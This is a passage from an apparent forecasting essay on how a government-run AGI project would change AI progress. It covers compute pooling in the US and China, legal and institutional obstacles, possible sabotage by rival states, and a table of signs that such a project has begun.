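The same procedure gives a different result for a Chinese project. Dean expected China to hold about 12% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2027 and to pool it in one national effort. He estimated that only about 3% of the world's compute went to Chinese work on AGI in late 2024, so pooling could roughly quadruple that share. But 12% is only three-fifths of what he expected the leading American developer to use, a gap of about five months if compute grows 3.4-fold a year. On those figures, a Chinese programme would greatly shorten China's lag without bringing the frontier forward. Better algorithms, or chips that American officials failed to count, could close the remaining gap.

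### Why the effect could be larger

The worked forecast treats chips and researchers as separate inputs, although AI systems may soon do much of the research. A project that pooled 2.5 times the compute could then run 2.5 times as many AI researchers, as well as larger experiments. If each improvement also made the next one quicker, a lead of a few months could widen. Hashim and colleagues describe evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI that makes this more plausible than it was when Berg and Ho made their estimate, though both companies were reporting on their own products.

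Public money would also matter more if private growth slowed. Epoch AI notes that AI capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and that once the top laboratories use most of the world's compute, they can keep growing quickly only if total compute production speeds up. It thinks that would take dramatic economic changes. A government might be the only buyer willing to pay for that. In the table of growth rates, pooling all American compute is worth 11 months of growth when compute grows fivefold a year and 22 months when it grows 2.25-fold.

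The state can also provide things that companies can't buy, such as quick approval of power stations, access to federal land and priority for scarce equipment. If the technology has reached its runway and electricity is the main obstacle, these powers could save more time than $244 billion would. Berg and Ho cite a gas project in Egypt as proof that a government can greatly speed up the building of very large power plants.

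### Why it could be smaller, or negative

Several workshop participants doubted that the companies could work together. The companies are commercial rivals, employees who dislike government control might resign, and military involvement could exclude the foreign researchers on whom the leading laboratories depend. Four participants noted that government laboratories are far behind the companies in computing power and especially talent. The legal position is also uncertain. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, explains that the president might use the Defense Production Act to control the supply of chips, which would effectively ban large private training runs, but experts dispute whether this would work without Congress or the courts.

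A cautious project would also deliberately move more slowly. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a board with legal authority should approve the training of each new model, and that work should stop when a system crosses set risk thresholds. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should start a national project, and considers only how to reduce its risks. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, favours a joint project between the United States and its allies, partly because it could be safer and more secure than the alternatives. It would begin with a pilot and take in other projects only at the end. A forecaster who assumes that any national project is a race could therefore expect it to speed up progress when it would slow it down.

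Rivals might also slow a national programme by threatening to sabotage it. Barnett and Scher, who oppose a national race to build advanced AI, describe a world in which governments slow one another's projects this way. A single huge project would be an easier target than several companies.

Pooling also ends the competition between companies, which Frey thinks progress at the frontier depends on. A single project could still fund rival teams, but if the next advance depended on an idea its managers thought unpromising, the project could reach it later than the companies would have, even with several times their compute.

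### Signs that should change the forecast

| Sign | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Congress gives a programme its own budget and legal powers | Much higher chance that the programme lasts |
| The government uses the Defense Production Act to direct chips to one buyer | Pooling has begun, so move the date earlier by months |
| Leading companies stop releasing models but keep buying chips | Possible secret project, so widen the range |
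| A rival state builds a multi-gigawatt site with no clear commercial customer | Higher chance of a large project, with its size roughly known |
| Senior researchers leave, or the merged project misses its first training run | Move the date later |
| Private AI investment falls sharply | Public money is worth more time |
| Officials relabel existing research budgets | Little or no change |

None of these signs is conclusive. Companies also hold back models for safety or commercial reasons, and a large site may be a speculative investment. Two or three signs together are much stronger evidence than one, provided they don't all come from the same source.

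The warning time varies. Abilene's builders expected to take about two years to reach 1.2 gigawatts, so a similar state site should be visible well before it trains anything. But xAI reportedly built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, and a government that took over existing sites would not need to build anything. In that case the first evidence might come from researchers' behaviour. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb.
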